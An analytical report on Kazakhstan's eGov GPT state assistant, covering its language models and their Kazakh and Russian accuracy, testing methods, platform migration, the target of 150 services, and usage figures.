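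## The language models and their accuracy in Kazakh and Russian

eGov GPT can call on several large language models, according to remarks by First Vice Minister Konyashkin that Ahn reports. The only one Ahn names is AlemLLM, which Konyashkin describes as the country's main national model. People can type or speak to the assistant in Kazakh or Russian. Konyashkin has said that it also works in English and understands the mixed phrasing people use in daily life.

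We can only guess which other models eGov GPT uses. *Sovereign computing infrastructure*, a web page of the state company National Information Technologies (NITEC), lists AlemLLM, KazLLM and the much smaller Sherkala as national models. NITEC has also used foreign models. Its December 2025 slides on the ITU's website list Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, as part of a tool that writes minutes of government meetings. eGov GPT may well combine Kazakh and foreign models, and the ministry could replace one of them without users noticing. Scores for AlemLLM alone are therefore only a rough guide to how well the assistant understands people.

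### AlemLLM and KazLLM

Officials presented AlemLLM in July 2025, and Astana Hub released it for public use on 7 August, according to The Astana Times' *AlemLLM Kazakh Language Model Now Publicly Available*. Astana Hub says it customized the model to give better answers in Kazakh, with technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI. El.kz's *Kazakhstan unveils Kazakh-language AI model* (2025) adds that developers created it on the "YuAI Lightning platform" during a visit by Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI's founder. The platform's name is probably a garbled version of Yi-Lightning, an earlier 01.AI model. If so, Kazakhstan's main national model is an adaptation of a Chinese one. Astana Hub's description does not specify the text used for the adaptation.

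AlemLLM has 247 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only about 22 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This reduces computing time but not memory use. At two bytes per parameter, the whole model takes about 494 gigabytes, and Astana Hub's instructions describe splitting it across eight graphics processors.

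KazLLM is older and better documented. The Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence (ISSAI) at Nazarbayev University developed it from Meta's Llama 3.1 between April and December 2024, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to ISSAI, the training data contained more than 150 billion tokens in Kazakh, Russian, English and Turkish, mostly from public websites, news articles and online libraries. The team added English texts translated into Kazakh. Astana Hub's *KazLLM project in 2024* mentions OpenAI's GPT-4o as the translator, so KazLLM may have learned some of its Kazakh, including mistakes, from a foreign model.

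ISSAI gave Astana Hub a non-exclusive license for KazLLM in December 2024. ISSAI (2026) told journalists in February that nobody had asked it to develop the model further since then, and that it did not know where the model was in use. NITEC's page nevertheless describes KazLLM as a model for government services. ISSAI compared a language model to an engine that somebody else still has to build a vehicle around.

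Astana Hub published scores for AlemLLM and several other models on six standard tests, which cover general knowledge, science, school mathematics, reading comprehension, common sense and choosing a sensible continuation of a text. ISSAI had earlier adapted the same tests into Kazakh with the help of universities and research institutes. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Model | Kazakh | Russian | Russian minus Kazakh |
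|---|---|---|---|
| AlemLLM | 82.6% | 84.8% | 2.2 points |
| Yi-Lightning | 81.2% | 83.4% | 2.2 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8% | 84.5% | 4.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 80.8% | 3.2 points |
| KazLLM 70B | 76.6% | 74.8% | −1.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9% | 75.2% | 11.3 points |
| QwQ 32B | 62.8% | 84.0% | 21.2 points |

Extra training in Kazakh put KazLLM 12.7 points above Llama 3.1 in that language, with about the same score in Russian. KazLLM is the only model on Astana Hub's list that does better in Kazakh than in Russian. AlemLLM scores only 1.4 points higher than Yi-Lightning in each language. If AlemLLM was built on Yi-Lightning, the customization helped its Kazakh no more than its Russian, perhaps because the Chinese model was already good at both.

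When AlemLLM came out, Gizzat Baitursynov, who chairs the ministry's committee on AI, said that it outperformed ChatGPT and Gemini in Kazakh. Its average score was five points higher than GPT-4o's, which supports the claim about ChatGPT, but the scores do not include any version of Gemini. In Kazakh, AlemLLM came first on only two of the six tests, general knowledge and science, while DeepSeek R1 did better on mathematics and reading. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and ISSAI counted about five major new GPT versions in the 13 months to February 2026, so the comparison was out of date well before eGov GPT appeared.

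These results don't show how well AlemLLM would understand a request for a government service. The six tests were originally in English, and their questions have little to do with Kazakhstan. *KazMMLU* (Togmanov, Mukhituly et al., 2025) presents a more local test, with 10,969 exam questions in Kazakh and 12,031 in Russian. But a model can pass an exam and still fail to infer that somebody who writes "I've moved in with my sister" needs to register an address.

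Local knowledge remains a weak point even for newer models. The International Society "Qazaq Tili" and OpenAI have a joint project on Kazakh that includes a 500-question test of history, traditions and culture. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answered 35.92% of the questions correctly, according to Qazinform's *AI trained in Kazakh language and culture to help preserve historical heritage* (2026). Astana TV had covered the project the day before under the headline that ChatGPT would now answer in Kazakh without mistakes. A low score on this test need not be a problem for someone requesting a certificate, because an assistant can look up the official procedure instead of relying on the model's memory, but the model must still understand the request.

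### The Alem.Cloud computers

The state runs its AI mainly on Alem.Cloud, a supercomputer with NVIDIA H200 graphics processors and a measured speed of 20.48 petaflops, or about 20 quadrillion calculations a second. According to NITEC, it ranked 104th on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers in 2026. A second machine, Al-Farabium, reached 17.93 petaflops and ranked 122nd. NITEC's *National Artificial Intelligence Platform* also gives their ranks as 86th and 103rd, probably from an earlier edition of the list.

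The assistant in the Astana self-service center, which the ministry calls alem.gpt, uses models that run on Alem.Cloud, according to GOV.KZ. TOP500 measures a computer's speed on a standard mathematical problem, so that speed does not convert directly into the number of conversations the computer can handle. More processors let the state run larger models and serve more people at once, but they do not make a given model's answers more accurate.

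Running the assistant in Kazakhstan narrows the choice of models. Birbayeva reports that Konyashkin has said officials may not use AI that processes data on servers abroad. If the same applies to eGov GPT, the ministry has to use models that it can install on its own machines, such as AlemLLM or Gemma. It could not simply switch to a commercial model that handled Kazakh better.

### Why Kazakh is harder than Russian

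Language models learn from text, and there is not much Kazakh text. The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan's Bid for AI Sovereignty* (2025) estimates that of 10,000 random web pages, about three would be in Kazakh, 605 in Russian and 4,337 in English. The figures come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive that many developers use for training. A model trained on that archive would get about 200 pages in Russian for every page in Kazakh.

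Developers have limited Kazakh text to work with. *Sherkala-Chat*, the 2025 paper on the smallest of the three national models, reports training on 19.45 billion tokens each of Kazakh and English, so that the model could transfer what it learned from English to Kazakh, and on 6.4 billion tokens of Russian and Turkish combined. The project of Qazaq Tili and OpenAI had collected 14 billion tokens of Kazakh by September 2026, according to Astana TV's *Енді Chat Gpt қазақ тілінде қатесіз жауап береді* (2026). Token counts from different projects are only roughly comparable because each model splits words differently. Kazakh words also carry long chains of suffixes, so any particular form appears in the training text less often than a word count would suggest.

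Text about government is scarcer still. *Instruction Tuning on Public Government and Cultural Data for Low-Resource Language* (Laiyk, Orel and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built to fill this gap. The researchers used GPT-4o to turn 1,376 texts from the government site gov.kz and 4,400 from Kazakh Wikipedia into 10,600 instruction-response pairs. About 58% of the pairs concern government matters such as legal assistance, healthcare and property law. Twelve native speakers with advanced degrees checked and corrected every pair.

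The annotators' corrections show what GPT-4o, a strong model in 2024, got wrong in Kazakh. Only 19.5% of the government pairs needed no correction, while 33.6% were corrected for poor structure or unnatural phrasing, 28.7% for grammar and 18.1% for word choice. GPT-4o sometimes replaced a Kazakh word with a Russian one even when the source text contained the right Kazakh word.

The models scored higher for correctness than for fluency. In a preliminary evaluation, two native speakers rated 100 pairs from each of four models on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4o got 4.38 for correctness and 4.04 for fluency, while Llama 3.1, on which KazLLM is based, got 3.54 and 3.07. An assistant with similar scores might usually find the right service but explain it in clumsy Kazakh, which can be enough to make a bilingual person switch to Russian. If many do, the ministry will see little demand for Kazakh in its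 logs and have less Kazakh text to learn from.

The shortage can be at least partly fixed. Laiyk and colleagues found that three smaller models, Qwen, Falcon and Gemma, improved consistently at both multiple-choice questions and written answers after training on the corrected pairs. This is encouraging for eGov GPT because the government owns far more text of this kind than the researchers collected, and also has records of the questions people ask.

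### Mixed speech

Many people in Kazakhstan mix Kazakh and Russian in one conversation or one sentence. The woman with the lost identity card in Ahn's example might write "Удостоверениемді жоғалтып алдым" ("I have lost my ID"), a Kazakh sentence in which the noun is Russian with a Kazakh ending. She might also write "Я потеряла удостоверение, не істеу керек?" ("I have lost my ID, what should I do?"), which begins in Russian and ends in Kazakh.

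Linguists count the Russian noun with the Kazakh ending as a loanword, part of how people speak Kazakh. They count only the message that changes language halfway as a switch between languages. Software has trouble telling the two apart because the alphabet gives few clues. Kazakh is still mostly written in Cyrillic, with the 33 Russian letters and nine of its own.

*Loanword or Switch?* (Savelyev, 2026) shows how poorly letters alone identify messages that switch between Kazakh and Russian. Savelyev, an independent researcher in Kazakhstan, was studying such messages in Telegram comments and online reviews. At first, he counted any message with both typically Kazakh and typically Russian letters as mixed. This rule flagged 27,628 of 241,576 Telegram messages, but when he checked the flagged messages by hand, only 460, or fewer than 2%, were real switches.

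He then labeled 3,076 messages as Russian, Kazakh or mixed, counting Kazakh with Russian loanwords as Kazakh, and set aside 461 to test several language-identification programs. The better version of FastText, a common ready-made tool, found only about half of the mixed messages. Lingua, another ready-made tool, found almost all of them, but nearly a quarter of the messages it labeled mixed were not. A neural network he trained on his own labels did best. It found 95% of the mixed messages, and 95% of the messages it labeled mixed were correct.

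Savelyev concludes that the main difficulty is distinguishing loanwords from switches between languages, more than the choice of program. His own labels are open to question because he assigned them alone and nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed. One message he had labeled as mixed contained no Kazakh.

Informal spelling can cause further errors. People often type Kazakh without its special letters, for example "кудай сактасын" instead of "құдай сақтасын" ("God forbid"). One program in the study identified the informal version as Kyrgyz, but recognized it as Kazakh once Savelyev restored the letters. An assistant might make the same mistake if someone typed "жеке куалик" for "жеке куәлік" (identity card). Whether eGov GPT would do so depends on a design choice that the ministry has not described. If the assistant first identifies the language of a message and then picks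 a model or set of instructions for that language, a wrong guess can cause errors in every later step. If a large model reads the message directly, it may process it correctly without identifying the language.

Savelyev's best program labeled 4.9% of 331,468 texts as mixing Kazakh and Russian. Since 85% of the texts were purely Russian, that amounts to about a third of those with substantial Kazakh. The share could be lower among requests to eGov GPT, because people may write more formally to the state than in a restaurant review. Still, an assistant that handled only Kazakh without Russian mixed in would fail many of the people who want to use Kazakh.

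*Low-resource Machine Translation for Code-switched Kazakh-Russian Language Pair* (Borisov, Kozhirbayev and Malykh, 2025) used translation to test how well models understand such messages. The researchers collected 618 Kazakh sentences from social media that contained some Russian, on average just under a quarter of the words, and two bilingual annotators wrote correct Kazakh and Russian versions. There was no mixed text to train on, so the researchers made some by replacing words in ordinary Kazakh sentences with Russian ones. They tried five ways of choosing the replacements, and only one improved the translation of real mixed sentences. It took the matching Russian word from an existing translation of the same sentence.

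BLEU scores measure, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation matches a human one. Before any artificial mixing, one of the models scored 36.0 on legal documents and 12.3 on the real mixed sentences. Mixing alone does not explain the gap, because the same model still scored between 29.6 and 35.2 when the researchers put Russian words into the legal documents. Slang, spelling and the looser grammar of social media probably caused most of the drop, although artificial mixing may also be easier to translate than real mixing. The best system scored 16.5 in the paper's abstract (16.1 in the introduction), just behind the 16.7 of the Russian company Yandex's commercial service. It beat Yandex in a human evaluation.

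These were specialized translation systems, and a current large language model would very likely do better. The results are more useful as a guide to testing eGov GPT. A ministry that tests it on well-written sentences with a few Russian words added could easily conclude that it handles mixed speech well.

People can also speak to the assistant, so transcription can introduce errors too. Qazinform reports that transcription models adapted to Kazakh are now 98% accurate, but it does not connect that figure to eGov GPT. If 98 words in 100 are correct and the errors are independent, about 82% of ten-word requests would be transcribed without a mistake (0.98¹⁰). Many of the mistakes would be harmless. But the project removed music and background noise from its 12,000 hours of recordings, so accuracy may be lower in a noisy Public Service Center.

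### Tests of the state's assistants

The published accuracy figures for state assistants are for eGov AI and related assistants. In 2025 Vice Minister Mun said the first available AI agent, which helps people obtain government services, was 75% accurate. According to Astana Hub, he added that staff at Public Service Centers were sending it hundreds of questions a day to find where it performed badly, so that developers could train it further.

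In the slides from the webinar on 9 December 2025, eGov AI started at 48.2%, rose to 71.7% in a second wave of testing and reached 75.3% in a third. The last figure is probably the one Mun rounded. The webinar's program, ITU's *National artificial intelligence platform (NAIP)* (2025), shows that National Information Technologies, which runs the assistant, supplied the speakers, so the figures are the company's own.

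| Assistant and test | Accuracy | Questions tested |
|---|---|---|
| eGov AI, initial level | 48.2% | Not given |
| eGov AI, second wave | 71.7% | Not given |
| eGov AI, third wave | 75.3% | Not given |
| eGov AI, manual test by staff | 86% | Not given |
| eGov AI in Kazakh, manual test by staff | 84% | 2,475 |
| Tax Helper | 60% | Not given (1,196 pieces of feedback) |

The improvement is large, but part of it may come from how the assistant was trained and tested. If developers train an assistant on the questions it got wrong and then test it on similar ones, its score rises faster than its ability to answer new questions. The slides do not show whether each wave used fresh questions. According to the slides, the company notified more than 700,000 users to widen the trial, which could have made the test more realistic, but they include no results from it.

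For the Kazakh version, the number of questions makes it possible to work out the sampling error, that is, how far the result could be off simply because of which questions the testers happened to ask. With accuracy p on n questions, the margin at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 2,475) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points either way. If the questions were a random sample of what people ask in Kazakh, the true accuracy would lie between about 82.6% and 85.4%. That is a precise result, and also a rather sobering one, since it means a wrong answer to roughly one question in six.

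The formula accounts only for chance, and the staff may not have asked the same questions as the public. Employees who know the official name of every certificate may phrase questions more clearly than a citizen would, which would make the assistant seem more accurate than it is. But Mun's staff were looking for weaknesses, which would have the opposite effect.

The scores of 84% in Kazakh and 86% for the general version don't establish that the assistant is nearly as good in Kazakh as in general, because the slides give neither the language nor the number of questions for the general version. With 300 questions, the margin of error on 86% would be almost four points either way. Even if the testers had asked 2,475 questions again, a two-point gap would be only borderline statistically significant.

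A bigger obstacle is that the two sets of questions may not have been equally hard. In the slides, the same assistant scored 75.3% in the third wave and 86% in the manual test, a difference of almost 11 points. The developers may have improved it in between, or the staff may have graded more generously or asked easier questions. Any of these could also hide a real gap between Kazakh and Russian, or create a false one. Tax Helper, which answers questions on tax law, scored 60%, which suggests that the topic matters a great deal as well.

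None of these figures measures eGov GPT, which files applications as well as answering questions and may run on different models. It is most likely better than eGov AI was in 2025 at understanding what people write, because the models have improved a lot since then, but it could still successfully complete less than 84% of applications.

### Ahn's proposal for a matched test

In his November opinion piece, Ahn proposes a test to answer the question the slides leave open. For each service in eGov GPT, native speakers would write the same realistic scenarios in Kazakh and Russian. Several testers would try each scenario by keyboard and by voice, using test accounts, on eGov Mobile and at terminals in multiple digital offices. Requests in mixed phrasing would form a separate group. Using the official procedures as the standard, the testers would record whether the assistant guides the visitor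 to the right service and brings in a consultant when it should. Ahn wants every request followed to its outcome and the results published. His immediate reason is that Kazakhstan may offer eGov GPT to other countries, as it already does with other eGov modules.

Matching the scenarios across the two languages removes the difference in difficulty and reduces the number of questions needed. If one scenario in ten works in one language and fails in the other, about 960 matched scenarios, or about 19 for each of the 50 services, would be enough to measure the gap between the languages to within two percentage points either way. With unmatched questions and an accuracy of around 85%, testers would need about 2,450 questions in each language for the same precision. The state's staff have already asked eGov AI that many questions in Kazakh.

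The mixed group needs more thought than Ahn gives it in the proposal. Savelyev's work shows that testers have to agree beforehand on what counts as mixed. If they include every Kazakh sentence with a Russian noun, the group will be full of ordinary Kazakh and the assistant will seem to handle switching well. Testers should also take the wording from real messages where they can, including misspellings, because native speakers tend to write properly when they make up test scenarios.

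Following requests through to their outcome is the most valuable part of the plan and the hardest to carry out. A tester cannot report her identity card lost while she still has it, and a dedicated test account helps only if the state registers contain a fictitious person to match it. The ministry could build a copy of the system for testing, or have testers stop before signing and compare the finished draft with the correct one. The second option would miss errors in submission and delivery but catch those that depend on language.

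If every service counts equally when the results are added up, a rarely used permit weighs as much as address registration. Weighting each service by its share of requests would instead give the share of citizens' requests that the assistant could complete correctly, which fits the 70% target much better. An outside team could write most of the scenarios, but it would need the ministry to provide the list of services, the weights and the test accounts.

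## How services are added, and progress towards 150

eGov GPT offered 50 services on 11 August 2026 and 51 on 6 October. The government wants 150 by the end of December. Whether that is realistic depends on how much work each new service takes, which the ministry has not explained. Its statements about the rest of the e-government system fill in part of the picture.

### What a service needs

Suppose the ministry wants to add driver's license replacement. The responsible agency should first simplify the rules. If they require a medical certificate that clinics already record electronically, the agency can stop asking drivers to attach it. The assistant could handle the current procedure without these changes, but it would have to ask every unnecessary question on the form.

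Developers then have to connect the assistant to the system that processes licenses, so that it can submit an application and retrieve the decision. The assistant also needs access to data in other registers, such as the driver's address.

Finally, the application form has to be machine-readable, so that software can tell what each field requires. For a replacement license, a machine-readable description of the form might make the reason for replacement compulsory and allow only "lost", "damaged", "expired" or "new surname" as answers. Once an assistant can work from such descriptions, adding a service mostly means writing and testing a new description. Without them, programmers have to write separate code for every form.

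| Step | Published evidence | What the evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Simplify the rules | Madiyev wants agencies to rebuild every service | The eGov 3.0 portal |
| Connect the agency's system | Bektenov ordered faster migration and integration | QazTech |
| Make the data reachable | More than 120 state databases feed the national AI platform | A platform for building AI agents |
| Make the form machine-readable | None | |

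The evidence for the first three steps is indirect, because officials were talking about related projects. Tastanova reported that in August Madiyev told central agencies to rebuild their services faster. Agency heads' performance targets for 2025 and 2026, published on Adilet, the state's online database of legal texts, also give them a formal reason to do this work. One target requires an agency to complete a digital project that redesigns a process, uses QazTech and cuts the time for handling requests by 20% with AI. But a minister could presumably meet that target with a project unrelated to eGov GPT.

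The figure of 120 databases comes from *Digital Qazaqstan* (Mun, 2026), a set of August slides that lists Mun as chief executive of Q.AI. Another slide gives the number of state databases as more than 300. If both figures refer to the same kind of database, the AI platform reaches about 40% of them. That may be enough for most popular services, which tend to need the same few registers of people, addresses, property and companies.

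Some transfers of government data do not help the assistant. According to Silk Way TV's *Kazakhstan to introduce AITU messenger in all government agencies*, all government bodies must send their data to Smart Data Ukimet, the state's analytics system. Mun's slides show that this system depersonalizes the data by turning personal details into codes. Analysts can still count households or spot trends, but an assistant cannot fill in a surname from a code, so it needs the original registers for that.

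No official has mentioned machine-readable forms, but creating them may be a fairly small step. The eGov portal already has to check what people type into its online forms, so its developers must have written down many of the rules in some way.

### QazTech and the ban on outside systems

Government agencies must now build their digital services on a single platform, QazTech. Agencies used to commission their own systems, some of which duplicated others in government. At a meeting on the change, Madiyev said he wanted digital solutions to work together "rather than as fragmented projects", according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Implementation of the President’s Instructions*. A shared platform should also simplify the work of eGov GPT's developers, since they can reuse one kind of connection instead of adapting to each agency's software.

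President Tokayev made the QazTech platform compulsory for new systems by an order of 10 December 2025. Since 1 January 2026, government agencies and quasi-public organizations, such as state companies, have not been allowed to create information systems outside it. The ban has a narrow exception, according to kt.kz's *Kazakhstan to suspend creation of new info systems by government agencies* (2025). If technical problems prevent a system from being built on QazTech, the government must take the case to the president's commission on digitalization.

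PrimeMinister.kz gives 1 April as the date of the move to QazTech, three months after the ban took effect. The platform probably existed before then, because the agency heads' targets already mention it for 2025. April more likely marks the start of its general use than its launch.

Madiyev's main argument for QazTech is speed. He told the government in August that it had cut the time needed to launch a service from several years to "weeks and months", partly through vibe-coding, in which developers describe what they want and an AI model writes the code. Abuova gives a shorter time of several weeks. Either would be a large improvement, but vibe-coding only speeds up the programming, and two ministries can still spend months arguing over whether a certificate is necessary.

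He also said that digital services had practically stopped failing after their systems moved. He gave the example of the first-grade enrollment service, which was in its second month without a failure. That is encouraging for a service that handled hundreds of thousands of applications, but two months is a short trial. "Failure" probably means an outage, so the record is little evidence that every application was processed correctly.

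### How far the migration has got

Only ten systems were fully working on QazTech, according to the August account on PrimeMinister.kz, although its headline is "All State Bodies of Kazakhstan Transferred to Unified QazTech Development Platform". The two-year migration plan lists 39 systems for 2026, and work on 36 of these was nearing completion. Another 25 were being moved or developed outside the plan. Madiyev said in Abuova's article that all agencies were "already working with QazTech", which an agency can do long before it has finished moving any of its systems.

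The ten working systems must overlap with the other groups, because 36 and 10 add up to more than 39. If all ten belonged to the 2026 plan, about 26% of the planned systems were in full operation, and the share was lower if some came from the extra 25.

On 6 October, Madiyev reported that the year's migration plan was 92% complete, according to Astana TV. This may not reflect any progress since August, because 36 ÷ 39 is also 92%. He may have been repeating the August figure and counting systems near completion as complete. Or the ministry may average the progress of all 39 systems and have reached the same number by coincidence. Astana TV's report does not make clear how many systems were fully working by then.

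Even if completed, the plan would not move most of the state's software. Silk Way TV counts more than 355 state systems and web resources. The 39 planned systems and the 25 extra ones would make up at most 18% of that total, though it includes websites that may never need to move.

A service can probably be added to eGov GPT before its system migrates to QazTech. The assistant already had 50 services in August, when only ten systems were fully working on QazTech, although this is not proof because one system can support many services. Older systems can also exchange data through the e-government gateway, and no official account describes migration as a requirement.

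### The faster gateway and eGov 3.0

The ministry has launched a new e-government gateway. PrimeMinister.kz reports that its maximum capacity and speed are 2.5 times those of the old one, and that the load grows by 25% a year. If the old gateway was at its limit, the extra capacity would last about four years at that rate (1.25⁴ ≈ 2.4).

More than 19 billion transactions passed through the gateway in the year to August, or about 600 a second on average. The state counted 292.5 million public services in 2025, which works out to about 65 transactions per service. Many of those transactions surely had nothing to do with an application, so 65 is a high estimate of what one application needs. Even at that rate, 150,000 uses of eGov GPT would have added less than 0.1% to the yearly load, an increase the old gateway could also have handled. A faster gateway will matter more if millions of people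 start using the assistant, and it may shorten the wait while the assistant looks up a record.

The government launched eGov 3.0, a new version of the portal built on QazTech, a few days before the August session. Madiyev said the old portal had been working at the limit of its technology. The new one removes unnecessary requirements and steps and includes a user feedback form. Only some of the popular services were available in the new format in August, and Madiyev wants agencies to rebuild the rest.

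This work could help the assistant a good deal, because a shorter procedure needs fewer questions in a chat. But eGov GPT had been running since April, so its first services cannot have depended on the new portal. The ministry also has not promised that every service it rebuilds for eGov 3.0 will appear in the assistant.

### The rule on agencies' own AI agents

According to Ahn, the only published source for this rule, central agencies' AI agents for citizens must connect to eGov GPT. Ahn does not give the rule's date or explain what connecting involves.

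The rule would fit earlier policy. In October 2025, the government's Digital Headquarters banned agencies from developing separate mobile apps and told them to use eGov or the domestic platform Aitu instead, according to the prime minister's website. The president's order on QazTech followed two months later. In both cases, the government was trying to stop agencies from each building the same thing.

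AI agents are especially easy to duplicate. Mun's slides describe the national AI platform as a "factory" for them, with a construction kit and ready access to language models and a supercomputer. The platform had more than 20,000 users, and the number was growing by 20% a month, which would increase it almost ninefold in a year. Without some rule, citizens could soon face dozens of government chatbots, some giving conflicting answers.

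Under the rule, agencies can still build agents as long as citizens don't have to look for them. This is compatible with the earlier plan, reported by Astana Hub, to develop 50 agents with government agencies. The rule would not affect agents for officials' own use, such as the budget forecaster. The ministry may already have reached 50, since Mun's slides give a figure of more than 50 agents for 2025, though some of these may have been trials.

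Connecting another agent to eGov GPT does not necessarily add services, although one that dealt with vehicles could add several at once. Qazaq Law, an agent that answers questions about legislation, has given more than 130,000 consultations. Connecting it would let people ask legal questions in eGov GPT but would not add any services.

### The count since August

Officials have published few figures since the August session, and they hardly change.

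| Date in 2026 | Services in eGov GPT | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 50 | Madiyev |
| 26 August | 50 | Konyashkin |
| 6 October | 51 | Madiyev |
| 30 November | About 50 | Ahn |

The November figure is the latest available in early December. It comes from an opinion piece, and Ahn may have been rounding an official number that was already several weeks old. Because he wrote "about", his figure could leave out a handful of new services, but he is unlikely to have missed a large release.

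The target is almost certainly 150 services in total, though the sources differ. Birbayeva wrote in August that the ministry would launch "at least another 150" by the end of the year, which would make about 200. But in the official account of Bektenov's order, also on PrimeMinister.kz, the total rises to 150, and Madiyev spoke of 150 in October. Their figure is more reliable because Bektenov and Madiyev are responsible for setting and meeting the target.

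The next table shows how many services the ministry would have had to add each month, from each date, to reach either total by 31 December.

| Starting from | 150 in all | Another 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 21 a month | 32 a month |
| 6 October | 35 a month | 53 a month |
| 30 November | 98 a month | 147 a month |

If the assistant had no services at the beginning of April, it gained its first 50 at about 11 or 12 a month. In the eight weeks after 11 August, it gained one more. On the day Madiyev reported that figure, Bektenov told the ministry to work faster, according to Номад's *В Правительстве рассмотрели исполнение поручений Президента по реализации мероприятий стратегии Digital Qazaqstan* (2026), a reprint of the government's account. As of 5 December, the ministry needed to add almost four services a day to reach 150.

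### Whether a hundred services could arrive at once

A monthly pace can be misleading because software is often released in batches. If developers spend months connecting a large system, the count stays flat until they finish, then jumps. The figures since August are equally consistent with this pattern and with a stalled project.

Connecting a single large system could add many services at once. The platform for social and labor services, for example, provides 49 services electronically and another 28 proactively, according to PrimeMinister.kz. If none of the 49 were in the assistant yet, connecting the platform could supply almost half of the hundred services still missing. But some probably are in it already, and many of the rest may be used too little to be among the 150 most requested services Madiyev promised in October.

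To meet the target, the ministry would need to have finished most of the work by now. Even if a service takes only six weeks to develop and launch, developers had to start on the last of the hundred by mid-November. No official has said how many services were under development.

The agencies also have other deadlines to meet. By August, 63 of 150 support measures for business had gone digital. Bektenov wants the Ministry of National Economy to redesign such measures and put them on eGov Business, a separate app for entrepreneurs, by the end of the year. He also gave the AI ministry six months, until February 2027, to modernize the state's licensing portal. Developers could still add licenses and permits to eGov GPT before then, but they might have to connect them again once the portal is modernized.

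A large batch would also need a lot of testing. With 50 services, there are 1,225 pairs that the assistant might confuse (50 × 49 ÷ 2), and with 150 there are 11,175. Confusion is more likely between similar services, such as certificates about the same apartment, than between a marriage certificate and a fishing permit. Testing each of 100 new services with 20 requests in Kazakh and the same 20 in Russian would take 4,000 trials. More tests would be needed to cover requests that mix the two languages and to check whether the new services had made the old ones less accurate.

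The ministry could avoid much of this work by loosening its definition of an available service to include those for which the assistant only opens the right form, much as the older eGov AI could. Adding a hundred services might then take days. A new service should count towards the 150 only if eGov GPT can also prepare the application and return the result.

A jump of several dozen services in late December is quite possible. Reaching 150 is less likely, because by early December officials had not announced a large release or named the services they were working on.

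### The utility backlog

The backlog of about 3,000 applications for utility connections shows why adding services to the assistant is not enough. Applicants who had waited more than three months by August (around 65 working days) had waited more than 13 times the five-day limit.

Madiyev blamed the utility companies, naming Almaty Su, Pavlodarenergo and the regional branches of QazaqGaz Aimaq as the worst offenders. He said that only Astana, Almaty Region and Zhetisu Region had organized the work properly. Their success suggests that the five-day limit can be met, although their pipes and cables may have more spare capacity than those elsewhere.

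If a utility receives 25 applications a week and can process only 20, its backlog grows by five a week, however well people fill in the forms. If an assistant makes applying so easy that 30 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a week. The utility needs more engineers, a simpler approval process or a manager who enforces the deadline.

A chat assistant could help if many of the applications were incomplete. For example, if five of the 25 weekly applications were resubmissions that the utility had returned because a document was missing, an assistant that caught these gaps beforehand would reduce the number to 20. The backlog would then stop growing, but it would not shrink. The published figures do not show how many of the 3,000 were waiting because of applicants' mistakes.

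Bektenov told the Ministry of National Economy and the akimats to fix this. They had two months, until around 11 October, to digitise the utilities' services and make sure that the companies met their deadlines. The government has not published the result. A digital system would at least show which company is holding up an application and for how long. But if utility connections were added to eGov GPT, they would count towards the 150 as soon as people could apply through the chat, even if applicants still waited three months for an answer.

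## Who uses the assistant, and the self-service offices

The government has published one figure for how often people use eGov GPT and one for the services they obtained through it. Both date from August 2026 or earlier. Madiyev's October remarks and the November and December reports on new digital offices contain no newer versions of either figure.

### Uses, people and completed services

PrimeMinister.kz gave Madiyev's August figure as more than 150,000 uses in its account of his report, but as more than 150,000 citizens in its account of the whole session. Both can be right only if hardly anyone used the assistant more than once. Abuova and The Times of Central Asia also wrote about uses, so "citizens" is probably a mistake.

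If people used the assistant three times each on average, the 150,000 uses would come from 50,000 people. The Government of Kazakhstan says the eGov Mobile app had 6.4 million monthly active users in 2025, so 50,000 people would be less than 1% of that number.

No official has defined what counts as a use of the assistant. It could be a finished conversation, a single message or just opening the chat. Someone who starts an address registration and begins again later that day may count as two uses. Some early users surely tried the assistant only out of curiosity.

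Birbayeva linked the figure of more than 20,000 completed services only to an "earlier announcement", so the count could date from any time between the April launch and the article in late August.

The assistant's apparent success rate depends on the date of the 20,000 figure. If both figures cover the same four months, about 13% of uses ended in a service. If use was steady at 37,500 a month and the 20,000 figure dates from a month after the launch, the share was 53%. This range is too wide to give a useful estimate of how often people succeed.

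### An estimate of uptake

The ministry has not published uptake, the share of all requests that people make through the assistant. The 150,000 uses are a rough upper limit on the number of requests completed through it, since each takes at least one use. The table compares the 150,000 uses with several possible counts of the services provided over four months.

| Base | Services a year | Four months | 150,000 uses as a share |
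|---|---|---|---|
| All public services, 2024 | 341 million | 113.7 million | 0.13% |
| All public services, 2025 | 292.5 million | 97.5 million | 0.15% |
| eGov.kz and eGov Mobile, 2025 | 51.5 million | 17.2 million | 0.87% |
| eGov, at the rate of January to October 2026 | 61.2 million | 20.4 million | 0.74% |

The four-month figures are a third of the yearly ones. That is reasonable for the portal and the app, because eGov.kz's *Since the beginning of 2025, over 26 million state services* (2025) counted just over half of the year's services in the first six months. The exact launch day matters a little more. If eGov GPT started on 30 April, it had been running for less than three and a half months by the August session, and the third share would be about 1%.

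The first two bases for comparison, which include healthcare, suit a claim about citizens' dealings with the whole state. The portal and the app are a fairer comparison for a new way to apply online, and even by that comparison the assistant accounted for at most about 1% of requests.

The real share was probably lower. If the assistant completed the 20,000 services over four months, they amount to 0.12% of the services on eGov.kz and eGov Mobile. Even if it completed all of them in one month, its share that month would be under 0.5%.

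The small number of services explains only part of the assistant's low uptake. If the 50 services made up 30% of requests on the portal and the app, people requested them about 5.2 million times in four months, and the assistant's 150,000 uses would be 2.9% of that. If people kept choosing the assistant at the same rate and the ministry reached 70% coverage, the assistant's share of all requests on the portal and the app would rise only to about 2%.

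The older eGov AI was used far more. Mun's figure of two million consultations by early April 2026 averages roughly 260,000 a month since its launch, seven times the monthly rate for eGov GPT. Asking a question is a smaller commitment than filing an application, and eGov AI appeared beside the search bar of a popular app, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that people disliked the new assistant.

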